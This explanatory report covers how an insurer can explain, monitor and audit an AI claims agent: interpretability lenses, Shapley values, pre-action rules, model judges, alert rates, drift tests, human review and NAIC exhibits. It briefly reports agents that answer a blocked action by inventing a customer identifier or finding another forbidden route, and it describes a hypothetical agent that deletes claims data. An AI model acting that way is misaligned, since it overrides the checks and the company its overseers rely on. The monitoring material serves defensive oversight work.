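Some newer tools translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a family of them based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each later number in a model would change if an earlier one changed slightly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the average as a fixed translation from a layer's activations to words. On the hire car claim, a lens might show "excluded" or "refuse" several layers before the model produced either word.

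Some positions in the text add mostly noise to the average. The improved J++ lens therefore sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the poor ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the older lens, but they ask readers to treat this as an early result.

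Other tools use a second language model trained to take activations as input and describe them in sentences. Sentences are easier to read than a list of words, but the second model may write something plausible that the activations don't support. Testers can check for this by training a model on a secret that only they know and seeing whether the tool recovers it, or by testing whether the activations can be reconstructed from the description.

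Some of these methods already run in production. According to Lindsey, Anthropic uses monitors built on tools that turn activations into text to check its own models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google has run probes on live Gemini traffic to detect misuse. Attribution graphs are still mainly a research tool for studying individual cases.

Lindsey also explains that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts most of its effort into fully explaining how models work, and now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. An insurer is unlikely to get a full mechanical explanation of an agent's decision soon.

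### What an insurer can do with a rented model

Activations exist on the machine that runs the model, so an insurer that rents a closed model never sees them. What it can test depends on what its supplier provides:

| What the insurer has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Text in and text out | Plant hints, ask reversed questions, replay decisions |
| Token probabilities as well | Hide parts of the input and measure how the probabilities shift |
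| Control over the written reasoning | Swap reasoning between runs |
| The model's weights, meaning the numbers fixed by training | Use probes, attribution graphs and lenses |

Activations from an open model would not explain the decision, because that model didn't make it. Anthropic investigates serious incidents involving its own models, and Lindsey notes that these inquiries often depend on which parts of the context drove a decision. That is close to what the hire car customer wants to know. But a supplier is unlikely to open such an inquiry over €450, so an insurer that wants one for a large group of customers should negotiate it in the contract.

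An insurer that runs an open model has all these options, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have published their code and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. It shouldn't try to store the activations, however. Suppose a model has 64 layers with 5,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number. The activations for a 17,000-token input would take up:

17,000 × 64 × 5,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 10.9 GB

One such call on each of 10,000 claims comes to 109 TB a month. The insurer can instead keep the input text and the exact model, and recalculate the activations if a customer disputes the decision, though the results may differ slightly because of rounding.

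### Shapley values for a fraud score

Some models in the process are easier to explain. Suppose the full trace also contains a call to a conventional fraud model, which scores the claim 40 out of 100, compared with 10 for the average claim. The score is higher because the accident happened soon after the policy renewal (A) and the insurer had no record of the hire company (B).

Feature attribution divides such a score among the inputs. The most common method uses Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide a joint gain among the members of a team. If v(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in set S, and there are n inputs in total, the value for input i is:

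φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In plain terms, the method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Let the invented scores be 10 with neither fact, 20 with A alone, 16 with B alone and 40 with both:

- **Early accident (A):** it adds 10 if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its value is 17.
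- **Unknown hire company (B):** it adds 6 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 13.

The two values add up to 30, the gap between this claim and the average. A model with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ possible sets of inputs, about a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of orders. Faster exact methods exist for models built from decision trees.

The result depends on how the software "leaves out" an input. It usually substitutes values from other claims, and a comparison with all customers can give a different result from a comparison with customers whose claims were undisputed. The insurer should record the comparison group, the inputs and the model version. The 17 points describe the fraud model and are not evidence that anyone committed fraud.

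Shapley values account for all 30 points, but they don't show what the agent did with the score. The fraud model turns facts about the claim into a number, and the software then adds that number to the agent's context, next to the policy clause and the invoices. The agent might ignore it, treat it as decisive or misread its scale.

The score's importance depends on the rule for using it, but the attribution stays the same whatever the rule. If the agent's instructions send claims scoring above 50 to a person, scores of 10 and 40 lead to the same treatment, so the 30 points make no difference. If the limit is 35, either fact alone would have left the claim below it, but together they sent it to a person. The insurer has to replay the decision with a different score to find out whether the score affected the refusal of the hire car. If the agent refuses in 48 of 50 runs with a score of 40 and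 in 47 of 50 with a score of 10, the score had little or no effect.

In principle, the insurer could calculate Shapley values for the agent itself by treating each document in its context as an input. But 30 documents form 2³⁰ sets, or about a billion, and the insurer would have to run the agent several times on each set because its decisions vary. Sampling would reduce the work, but many sets would make no sense, such as an invoice without a policy. Replacing the one clause that looks wrong takes far fewer runs and answers the customer's question directly.

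### What the insurer can say about the hire car

Of the evidence here, only the replay lets the insurer say that the old wording very probably caused the refusal. The table shows what the insurer could conclude from the other methods if they gave the results described above. The rows on activations apply only if the insurer runs an open model.

| Evidence | What the insurer can say | What it can't conclude |
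|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | "The agent wrote that the policy excludes hire cars before it refused the €450." | That the clause caused the refusal, or that nothing else did |
| Reversed questions | "In tests, the agent read this clause consistently." | That it relied on the clause on 10 March |
| Swapped reasoning | "In tests, more than half of the old wording's effect passed through the written reasoning." | That the reasoning mentioned every influence |
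| Probe | "The model's activations showed that it had registered an exclusion." | That it used the exclusion |
| Attribution graph, with an intervention | "Suppressing the units linked to the exclusion stopped the refusal." | That the graph shows every path to the refusal |
| Activations turned into text | "Words about exclusion appeared in the readout before the reply." | That the readout is complete, or that those words led to the refusal |
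| Shapley values | "An early accident and an unknown hire company raised the fraud score from 10 to 40." | That the score affected the refusal |

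## Watching decisions as they are made

A replay can show the hire car customer why the insurer refused the €450, but only after the letter has gone out. A monitor is a rule, statistical test or model that checks an agent while it is in use, so it can act sooner. In the invented claim, the search returned version 7 of the clause at 14:20 and the letter left at 14:21, so a monitor had about a minute to stop the letter.

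| When the check runs | Delay | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action (a fixed rule) | Usually milliseconds | Breaches that stored data can settle, such as a wrong document version | Questions of judgement, and anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| On a single output (often a second model) | One to several seconds | A letter that contradicts its sources, a misread receipt | Errors that both models make, and facts missing from the second model's input |
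| Across many decisions (a statistical test) | None for the customer, but days or weeks until an alarm | A rise in refusals, complaints or errors | Single errors, and faults that were there from the start |

### Fixed rules before an action

The agent's software can hold each tool call until a small program has compared it with the company's data. Without this check, many tools will carry out any correctly formatted request. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, an airline's cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the airline's policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks produced no error message. They added four rules that read the booking before each change and either allowed the change or returned a reason for refusing it. The agent's success rate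 rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

The rules varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage rule blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. An insurer therefore has to measure each rule separately, because a good average can hide a rule that mostly blocks legitimate calls.

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model draft them from a written policy. Some drafts were unusable. For example, the instruction to authenticate the customer before any action became a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication. Their software removes such faults and then tries the remaining rules on transcripts of old runs. During development, this test exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in successful runs.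 An insurer could likewise test a new rule on last month's traces before letting it block anything.

On the airline tasks, the finished rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The number of calls that followed the policy fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. These figures come from a vendor, Corners, which employs all three researchers.

Checking such a rule takes microseconds. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports under 10 milliseconds per run for its fixed checks, compared with 1.2 seconds for each call to a model. It calls the model on 3.1% of actions, which keeps the average delay to 73 milliseconds per run. *VIGIL* (2026) first translates written instructions into logic. The check itself takes 0.27 seconds, but the translation needs a model call that brings the total to 4.38 seconds. Rules can also cover the order of steps. The system in *Enforcing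 Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) rejects a tool call if a required earlier call is missing, so it could stop a payment that had skipped the fraud check.

In the hire car case, the insurer could run the register's check of the wording against the renewal date before sending the letter, and hold any refusal that fails the check.

An agent can still go wrong after a rule blocks an action. On one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept triggering the same rule and never finished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that reacted to a block by inventing a customer identifier or finding another forbidden way to proceed. The insurer should send a claim to a person after a second block. If the rule's own program crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which suits a benchmark, but an insurer should hold the payment or refusal.

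### Models as judges

Companies often use a model as a judge for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether a letter explains a clause fairly. The model reads an agent's output or its whole run and returns a verdict.

Model judges can agree closely with people when the question is narrow. In *SecRespond* (2026), models that graded security work against a detailed rubric reached a kappa of 0.94 with a human expert, which is close to perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 86.7% of cases, while people agreed with each other on 88.9%.

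Judges do much worse when they have to interpret a policy or follow a long run. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with two human annotators on 207 policy checks. The annotators found violations in 20% of the checks and the judge in 77%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on simple questions, such as which files an agent had read, but not on whether a long log showed the agent had followed all its instructions.

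A judge can also agree with people on most runs while missing most violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three leading models agreed with people on 24 of 30 runs in one benchmark, one fewer than if it had passed every run, and found only one of the five violations.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested several judges on τ²-bench. Two people labelled 120 conversations, and in 11 of them the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. GPT-4.1-mini, reading the full conversations, passed 10 of the 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. With the policy document in its prompt, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A judge could also be consistent without being accurate. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of all conversations but agreed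 with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

A very simple program also caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened. Someone has to specify in advance whether a change is due, and the program can't detect errors in the content of a change that was due. It would have passed the hire car claim, because a payment was due and the agent made one.

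Judges also need complete evidence. In the same study, a model that had to approve changes rejected a valid change to an order five times because the order's status was missing from its record. The status began at character 950 of a tool result, and the software had cut that result at 800 characters.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 motor, property and health insurance claims and found that they were not yet consistently reliable at deciding them. An insurer should therefore ask a judge narrow questions, such as whether the amount in the letter matches the payment, rather than whether the decision was right.

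### What sways a judge

Older judge models often preferred whichever of two answers came first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that this position bias had almost disappeared from 2026 models, but that all five it tested still had a bias linked to length. Sentiment and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), in contrast, measured almost no length bias in 21 judges. It used one rubric and one way of varying length, and warns against generalising from them.

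Judges may also favour text from related models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a study in which models favoured job applications written by their own family, with a bias of 67% to 82%. Adding a second judge from the same family is a weak remedy. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), doing so raised accuracy under misleading appeals to authority from 66.5% to 74.0%, but a judge from another family did better on three of the four biases tested.

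Few users check for these biases. Only 13 of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) had tested their judges for bias. An insurer can run a basic test cheaply by making letters that experts have already assessed longer or warmer, without changing the decision in them, and counting how often the judge's verdict changes.

### How many alerts are real

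Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of the invented insurer's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong, and that a monitor catches 90% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the correct ones:

- Real alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 / 585 ≈ 15%

Catching every wrong decision would raise that share only to 17% (100 of 595). Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48% (90 of 189), so the insurer should work on false alarms first.

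It could also check only the riskier claims. Suppose 2,000 of the claims involve a refusal or a large sum, and these contain 80 of the 100 wrong decisions. Or it could give every alert a second check with the same error rates. The table shows the results, rounded to whole alerts.

| Arrangement | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real | Wrong decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all claims | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
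| One check on riskier claims only | 168 | 72 | 43% | 28 |
| Two checks on all claims, with independent errors | 106 | 81 | 77% | 19 |
| Two checks on all claims, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 329 | 81 | 25% | 19 |
| Two independent checks on riskier claims only | 70 | 65 | 93% | 35 |

The third row is probably too optimistic if both checks are language models, because models tend to make the same mistakes. A fixed rule or a lookup in another database makes a better second check. Every arrangement that produces fewer alerts also misses more errors, so the insurer has to compare the cost of a missed error with the cost of a reviewer's time.

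### Calibrating a judge on labelled cases

The 90% and 5% have to come from measurements on the insurer's own claims. Two experts should label a set of past decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. The insurer can adjust the judge's instructions on half of the set and measure the error rates on the other half. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain only about ten wrong ones, so the set also needs errors confirmed by complaints or replays, though these may be easier to spot than other errors.

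The sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags, and the specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to estimate the true share of wrong decisions from the share flagged:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 585 alerts in 10,000 decisions, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, which matches the true rate.

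However, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured specificity. If the insurer had measured it as 96%, the formula would give 2.2%, and at 94% the result would be negative. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled correct decisions. The correction works much better when wrong decisions are common. If 20% of decisions were wrong, the same two measurement errors would move the estimate only to 21% or 19%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds that the formula becomes less stable as the judge gets weaker, because the denominator shrinks.

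If the insurer changes the judge, it can reuse the labels by running the new judge on the same claims. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the judge's old error rates still apply after a change of agent only if the judge is as accurate on the new agent's output as it was on the old agent's.

If a monitor never raises an alert, no formula can recover the true error rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a case at their own company, Lumivate, whose agent takes food and drink orders. People found 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automatic gate flagged none of them. This is one of the few published results on monitoring a deployed agent, but the figures are the vendor's own and come from generated test conversations, not live traffic.

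The judge did note a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so none of the notes reached it. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents under brand voice. An insurer can test for this kind of fault by planting a claim with a known error and checking whether anyone receives the alert.

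### Drift across many decisions

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or behaviour compared with a reference period. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a fixed set of test requests whose outcome changes after an update. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests for someone to inspect.

For the hire car claim, the warning would have been that the test results stayed the same. The test claims for hire cars should have switched from refusal to payment when version 8 took effect. An insurer that looked only for unexpected changes would have missed the problem, so it has to write down the new correct answers when it changes the policy.

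A drift test on live refusals would probably have missed the fault for the same reason. If the agent had refused 20% of hire cars in both December and February (invented figures), the test would have shown no change, even though the share should have fallen under the new wording. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but for different reasons. A drift test can also miss a fault that is already present in the reference period. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models' performance in long conversations declined from the first turn, so the detectors had no period before the decline to compare with.

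Repeated testing causes the opposite problem, too many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on new data every week for a year, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of raising at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) repeated a common test after every new observation, on data from two sources in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams from one source and 67% from the other.

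Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets. A simplified version for the insurer could work as follows. Staff check randomly chosen decisions one at a time, and up to 2% may be wrong. The account starts at W₀ = 1, and each check changes it:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λ(xₙ − 0.02))

Here xₙ is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. With λ = 4, a wrong decision multiplies the account by 4.92 and a correct one by 0.92. If exactly 2% of decisions are wrong, the account doesn't grow on average, since 0.02 × 4.92 + 0.98 × 0.92 = 1. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often staff look at it.

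Two errors in the first 20 checks would leave the account at 5.4, and three would take it to 29 and raise the alarm. If the true error rate had risen to 10%, the alarm would come after about 43 checks on average. A long run of correct decisions shrinks the account and delays a later alarm. Li's method reduces this loss by adjusting each bet to the results so far. In the same tests, it raised false alarms in about 3% of streams.

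Li also checks whether the judge, rather than the agent, has changed. The current judge regularly rescores 200 old cases that have fixed human labels. The agent can't affect those cases, so if the scores move, the judge has changed. This method detected a real, subtle change of judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. On the first dataset, detection took a median of 498 decisions, or about a day and a half at the invented insurer's volume.

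### Which signal would have revealed the old wording

Suppose, for simplicity, that from 1 January the fault affects one hire car claim a day. By the date of the customer's letter, 10 March, it would have affected about 69 claims.

| Signal | Would it reveal the fault? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates and response times | No | Never |
| Test claims with answers updated for version 8 | Yes | Before the first customer, if staff run them before version 8 takes effect |
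| Rule comparing the wording with the renewal date | Yes | 1 January, before the first letter |
| Judge that sees only the clause the agent retrieved | No, because the letter matches it | Never |
| Judge that also sees the customer's current wording | Probably | The first days of January |
| Share of hire cars refused | Probably not | Perhaps never |
| Complaints, if one customer in ten complains after two weeks | Yes, if someone checks the wording | About 24 January on average |
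| Staff checks on a random 1% of decisions | Yes, if they use the current wording | About 10 April on average |

The rule is the most efficient check. It takes milliseconds and applies to every clause, so nobody has to foresee a problem with hire cars. But if version 8 had been missing from the register, only the complaints, the staff checks or a judge with the right document could have exposed the fault.

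### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most companies rely on people to catch what automatic checks miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes returned code with an error the visible tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors (39%). For 79% of the errors they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on a task when they noticed the error and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time went on repairs.

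How people checked mattered more than whether they checked. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. An insurer should therefore ask a reviewer a specific question, such as "Which wording applied when this customer renewed?", rather than simply ask for approval of a letter. The question would send the reviewer to the relevant document.

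An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is weak evidence. The study didn't test time pressure directly, but in separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they checked less when in a hurry, and one said they might not notice doing so.

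The participants were programmers in a laboratory, and experienced claims handlers may do better on familiar documents. The more skilled programmers did find more errors, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Better displays of an agent's work don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display made people faster and more confident at finding errors but not noticeably more accurate. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills reviewers need. An insurer could counter this by having handlers decide some claims without seeing the agent's answer.

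*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more cases to people can even reduce safety, because tired reviewers start to approve everything. Suppose reviewers who receive all 585 alerts recognise 40% of the 90 real errors and stop 36. If they receive only the 168 alerts from riskier claims and have time to recognise 80% of the 72 real errors among them, they stop about 58. The insurer can measure its own reviewers' detection rate by mixing claims with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

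### Responding to an alert

The first response is to hold only the action in question. On the invented claim, the agent could still have paid the undisputed €1,400 while the software held back the refusal, and the customer would have had most of the money on time.

The claim then goes to a person with the authority to change the decision. That person needs to see the customer's current policy wording, the renewal date and the clause the agent read, side by side. The insurer also needs a deadline for the review, because a month in a queue harms the customer too.

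If a second alert shows the same mismatch, the problem probably affects more than one claim. The insurer can then remove the agent's permission to refuse hire cars and let it continue its other work. This is quicker and less disruptive than switching the agent off, and it stops further harm while engineers look for the cause.

Rolling back to an earlier release, the usual remedy when a new release causes a fault, would not have helped here because the previous release would also have retrieved version 7. The insurer has to correct the search instead, for example by filtering on the renewal date. Before restoring the permission, staff should run the test claims for hire cars under both wordings. Neither a rollback nor a repair recalls letters already sent.

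The insurer therefore has to find every affected customer. It can search the traces for hire car claims in which the agent received version 7 and the customer had renewed on or after 1 January. If it learned of the fault only from the complaint on 24 March, the search would return about 83 claims. At the 96% refusal rate from the replay, the agent would have refused about 80 of them, and at €450 each the insurer would owe those customers about €36,000.

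The insurer searches for the cause rather than for complaints because most of the 80 may never have complained. This search would still miss customers who asked the agent beforehand whether their policy covered a hire car, were told it didn't, and never hired one. To find them, the insurer also has to search its traces of customer enquiries for version 7.

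## Turning production records into evidence for an insurance supervisor

Suppose the insurer in the invented motor claim has repaid the roughly 80 customers it underpaid and repaired the search. A supervisor who reads the incident report will probably ask whether the agent is using the right policy wording this month, and how the insurer would know if it weren't. To answer, the insurer needs recent evidence that its controls work across all its claims, which the file on one hire car doesn't provide.

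### From continuous auditing to continuous assurance

Auditors traditionally take a sample of last year's transactions and report on whether the controls worked, sometimes many months after a fault began. In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an alternative, which accountants call continuous auditing. Their software at AT&T Bell Laboratories took figures from a large billing system while it ran, compared them with expected values and alerted auditors to differences.

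Accountants usually call it continuous monitoring when managers check their own operations in this way, and reserve "auditing" for checks by people independent of those managers. Continuous assurance is evidence, produced and checked on an ongoing basis, that stated controls work, for someone such as a supervisor who has to rely on those controls without running them. Continuous checks usually run at intervals. An insurer might run one every night, another every month and a third every quarter.

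Assurance also differs from the live alerts in the previous section, which concern single decisions, because it includes checking that the alert rules themselves work. If the rule that compares the clause with the renewal date has raised no alert for three months, someone still has to test whether it is running.

Connecticut may be moving in this direction. Its 2024 bulletin on AI requires insurers to certify their compliance every year, which the NAIC's model bulletin does not (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, 2024). Rodriguez reported on 4 December that the state has now proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

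### From a claim about the agent to an independent check

To turn production records into evidence, the insurer can start from a statement about the agent and work towards the data that would prove it wrong:

1. **Claim.** Write a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The agent is accurate" is too vague to test.
2. **Control.** Name the thing that is supposed to make the sentence true, such as a filter, a rule or a human review.
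3. **Test.** Decide how to find out whether the control works. For a rule that holds faulty letters, staff can feed it a faulty letter.
4. **Telemetry.** List the recorded fields that the test needs, and check that the software really stores them.
5. **Threshold.** Set the result that counts as a failure before anyone has seen the figures.
6. **Owner.** Name one person who must respond to a failure and has the authority to do so.
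7. **Independent check.** Have someone outside the owner's team choose their own cases and repeat the test from the original records.

The table shows how this applies to the claim that the agent applies the policy wording in force. All the details are invented. This claim needs several tests because software can determine which wording the agent received, but usually only a person can judge whether the agent applied it correctly.

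| Part of the chain | "The agent applies the policy wording in force" |
|---|---|
| Claim | In every motor claim, the agent receives the wording in force for that customer and applies it correctly |
| Control | The search filters clauses by renewal date, and a rule holds any refusal based on the wrong version |
| Test of the wording received | Every night, separate software works out the right version for each claim and compares it with the version in the trace |
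| Test of the rule | Every week, staff put 20 claims with superseded clauses through a test copy of the agent |
| Test of the application | Every month, two claims handlers independently review 300 randomly chosen decisions |
| Telemetry | Clause version and hash, renewal date, result of the rule, text of the letter, and the letter service's own count of letters |
| Threshold | No mismatched versions, all 20 planted claims held, at most two wrong decisions in 300; missing data counts as a failure |
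| Owner | The head of motor claims, who must respond within one working day and can withdraw the agent's permission to refuse claims |
| Independent check | Every quarter, internal auditors pick 50 decisions from the payment and letter records, repeat the tests, and compare the register of wordings with the documents that customers received |

If the nightly test had run in February 2026, when the old wording affected one hire car claim a day, it would have found 28 mismatches in 10,000 claims. The agent received the right version for 99.72% of claims, so it would have passed a test that required 99%. Requiring zero mismatches is reasonable here because software can check every claim and the right version is a matter of fact. The same standard would be unrealistic for the monthly review, since experienced handlers make mistakes too.

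The auditors' last task matters because the nightly test and the rule both rely on the register, so neither can detect a wording that is missing from it. The auditors can find such a wording only by looking at what the insurer sent its customers.

Reviewing 300 decisions twice, at ten minutes per review, takes about 100 hours a month, so the insurer can't do this for every statement about the agent. It should give priority to faults that are common or hard to reverse. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, made a similar distinction at a meeting in August 2026. A chatbot's false answer can mislead customers, but a person can correct it. An agent that permanently deletes the company's claims data to free storage space could do damage the company can't recover from. The deletion fault deserves its own row even if it has never happened.

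### The NAIC's four exhibits

In the United States, the NAIC has drafted a set of questions for insurance supervisors called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that regulators renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to reduce confusion about its purpose. The supplement gives examiners a common way to gather evidence, and they can use some or all of it. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

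Version 5.0, which has four exhibits, appears in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers from August. The right-hand column assumes a U.S. insurer runs the same invented claims agent.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | How the claims agent would appear |
|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers of AI systems and models in each area of the business, with a model inventory | As a generative or agentic model with direct consumer impact, under claims |
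| B | Its programme for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist | Under the questions on human review, errors, complaints and suppliers |
| C | Fifteen answers about each high-risk model, including its version, limitations, testing and any regulatory action | Only if the insurer rates the model as high-risk |
| D | The source and use of 25 types of data, from aerial images to weather | Under types such as vehicle data, but with no row for policy wordings |

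Exhibit A separates models with a direct effect on consumers from those with a material financial impact. The supplement defines a financial impact as material if it is large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances, and the €36,000 that the invented insurer owed would hardly do that. The hire car fault would therefore be easy to overlook without the consumer category, which expressly includes decisions to deny claims.

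Exhibit D has a more serious gap. Its list suits a pricing model, which calculates a premium from facts about a driver and a car. The insurer could fully describe its language model's training and test data without mentioning the search index that held the superseded clause. An examiner could add policy wordings under "other" data, but would need to know that the wordings matter.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, said at the August meeting that approving an AI model may not be the same as approving the system in use, which may also include prompts, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions. He cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in computing budget improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59%, with no retraining.

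Exhibit C also includes the date of the last model test. If the invented insurer had tested its agent on 15 December 2025, it could have entered that date truthfully and shown a good result, because the fault did not begin until 1 January 2026.

### The pilot and the insurers' objections

Regulators in ten states planned to start trying the questions in January 2026, according to the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). After California and Louisiana joined, the pilot began in March with 12 states and was due to run through September. Some states used the questions in examinations of how insurers treat customers, while others used them in financial reviews or general inquiries, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

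Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers' trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it started. In December 2025, regulators held a half-day session to hear comments and edit the draft on screen, according to the NAIC's minutes. Margin notes in the pilot draft suggest what the groups wanted. Several record requests to limit questions to "material" systems or effects. In another, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected that some of the information varies from case to case.

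This is partly fair, because a large insurer may have hundreds of models, and full answers on all of them would make the few that refuse claims hard to find. States can also adapt the questions, so an insurer that operates in several might have to answer different versions. But limiting the questions to financially material systems would leave out many that can harm individual customers.

After the first months of the pilot, regulators made these changes, among others, as staff explain in a list of revisions to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*:

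- Exhibit A now counts generative and agentic models separately from other kinds, including generalised linear models, a standard statistical method in insurance pricing. It also contains an explicit request for a model inventory.
- Exhibit B has new questions on how the insurer explains its models' decisions and how it monitors and tests models built by suppliers. Insurers that refer to a policy document must name it and give the page.
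- The definitions now cover agentic AI and direct consumer impact. Either the regulator sets the threshold for materiality, or the insurer sets its own and discloses it.
- The instructions stress that the supplement adds to existing examination handbooks and that an examiner can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer's use of AI is limited or low-risk.

Version 5.0 also states that its governance questions don't create new requirements, and it lets insurers refer to answers they have already given another state.

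Regulators planned two more rounds of public comment, then a vote on a final version of the supplement at the NAIC's autumn meeting. The NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) minutes confirm that goal, and *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) gives the dates as 14–17 November, in Dallas. It is unclear whether the members adopted the supplement there. Even if they did, each state would decide how to use it.

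### Which questions telemetry can answer

Most of the supplement's questions need evidence from both documents and production traces. Many concern documents and responsibilities, which no trace will explain, while others concern what happened in production, where a policy document proves little.

| Question based on the supplement | What telemetry can show | What needs a document or a person |
|---|---|---|
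| Which AI systems affect consumers directly? | Which agents ran, and which tools they used | The inventory and the reason for each risk rating |
| Is there a human in the loop? | How often reviewers changed or stopped a decision, and what they saw | Reviewers' authority, training and workload |
| How does the insurer find and resolve errors? | Alerts, response times, corrections and repayments | The procedure, and the decision on whom to repay |
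| How does it test and monitor the model? | Test results over time, and which version ran | The reasons for choosing those tests and thresholds |
| How does it oversee suppliers? | Changes in model names, and results before and after | Contract rights to notice, testing and audit |
| Does the agent comply with claims settlement law? | The decisions, and how long customers waited for them | A legal analysis of the rules and the wording |
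| What does the board do? | Almost nothing | Minutes, reports and the board's decisions |

The two kinds of evidence are most useful when they differ. If the inventory lists 12 agents and the gateway's records show 14 (invented figures), the insurer has two agents that nobody assessed. The insurer should compare tools in the same way, because an agent that gains a tool for making payments may still have the same entry in a model inventory. Imsirovic cited a UK study of more than 177,000 agent tools in which the number of servers able to make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

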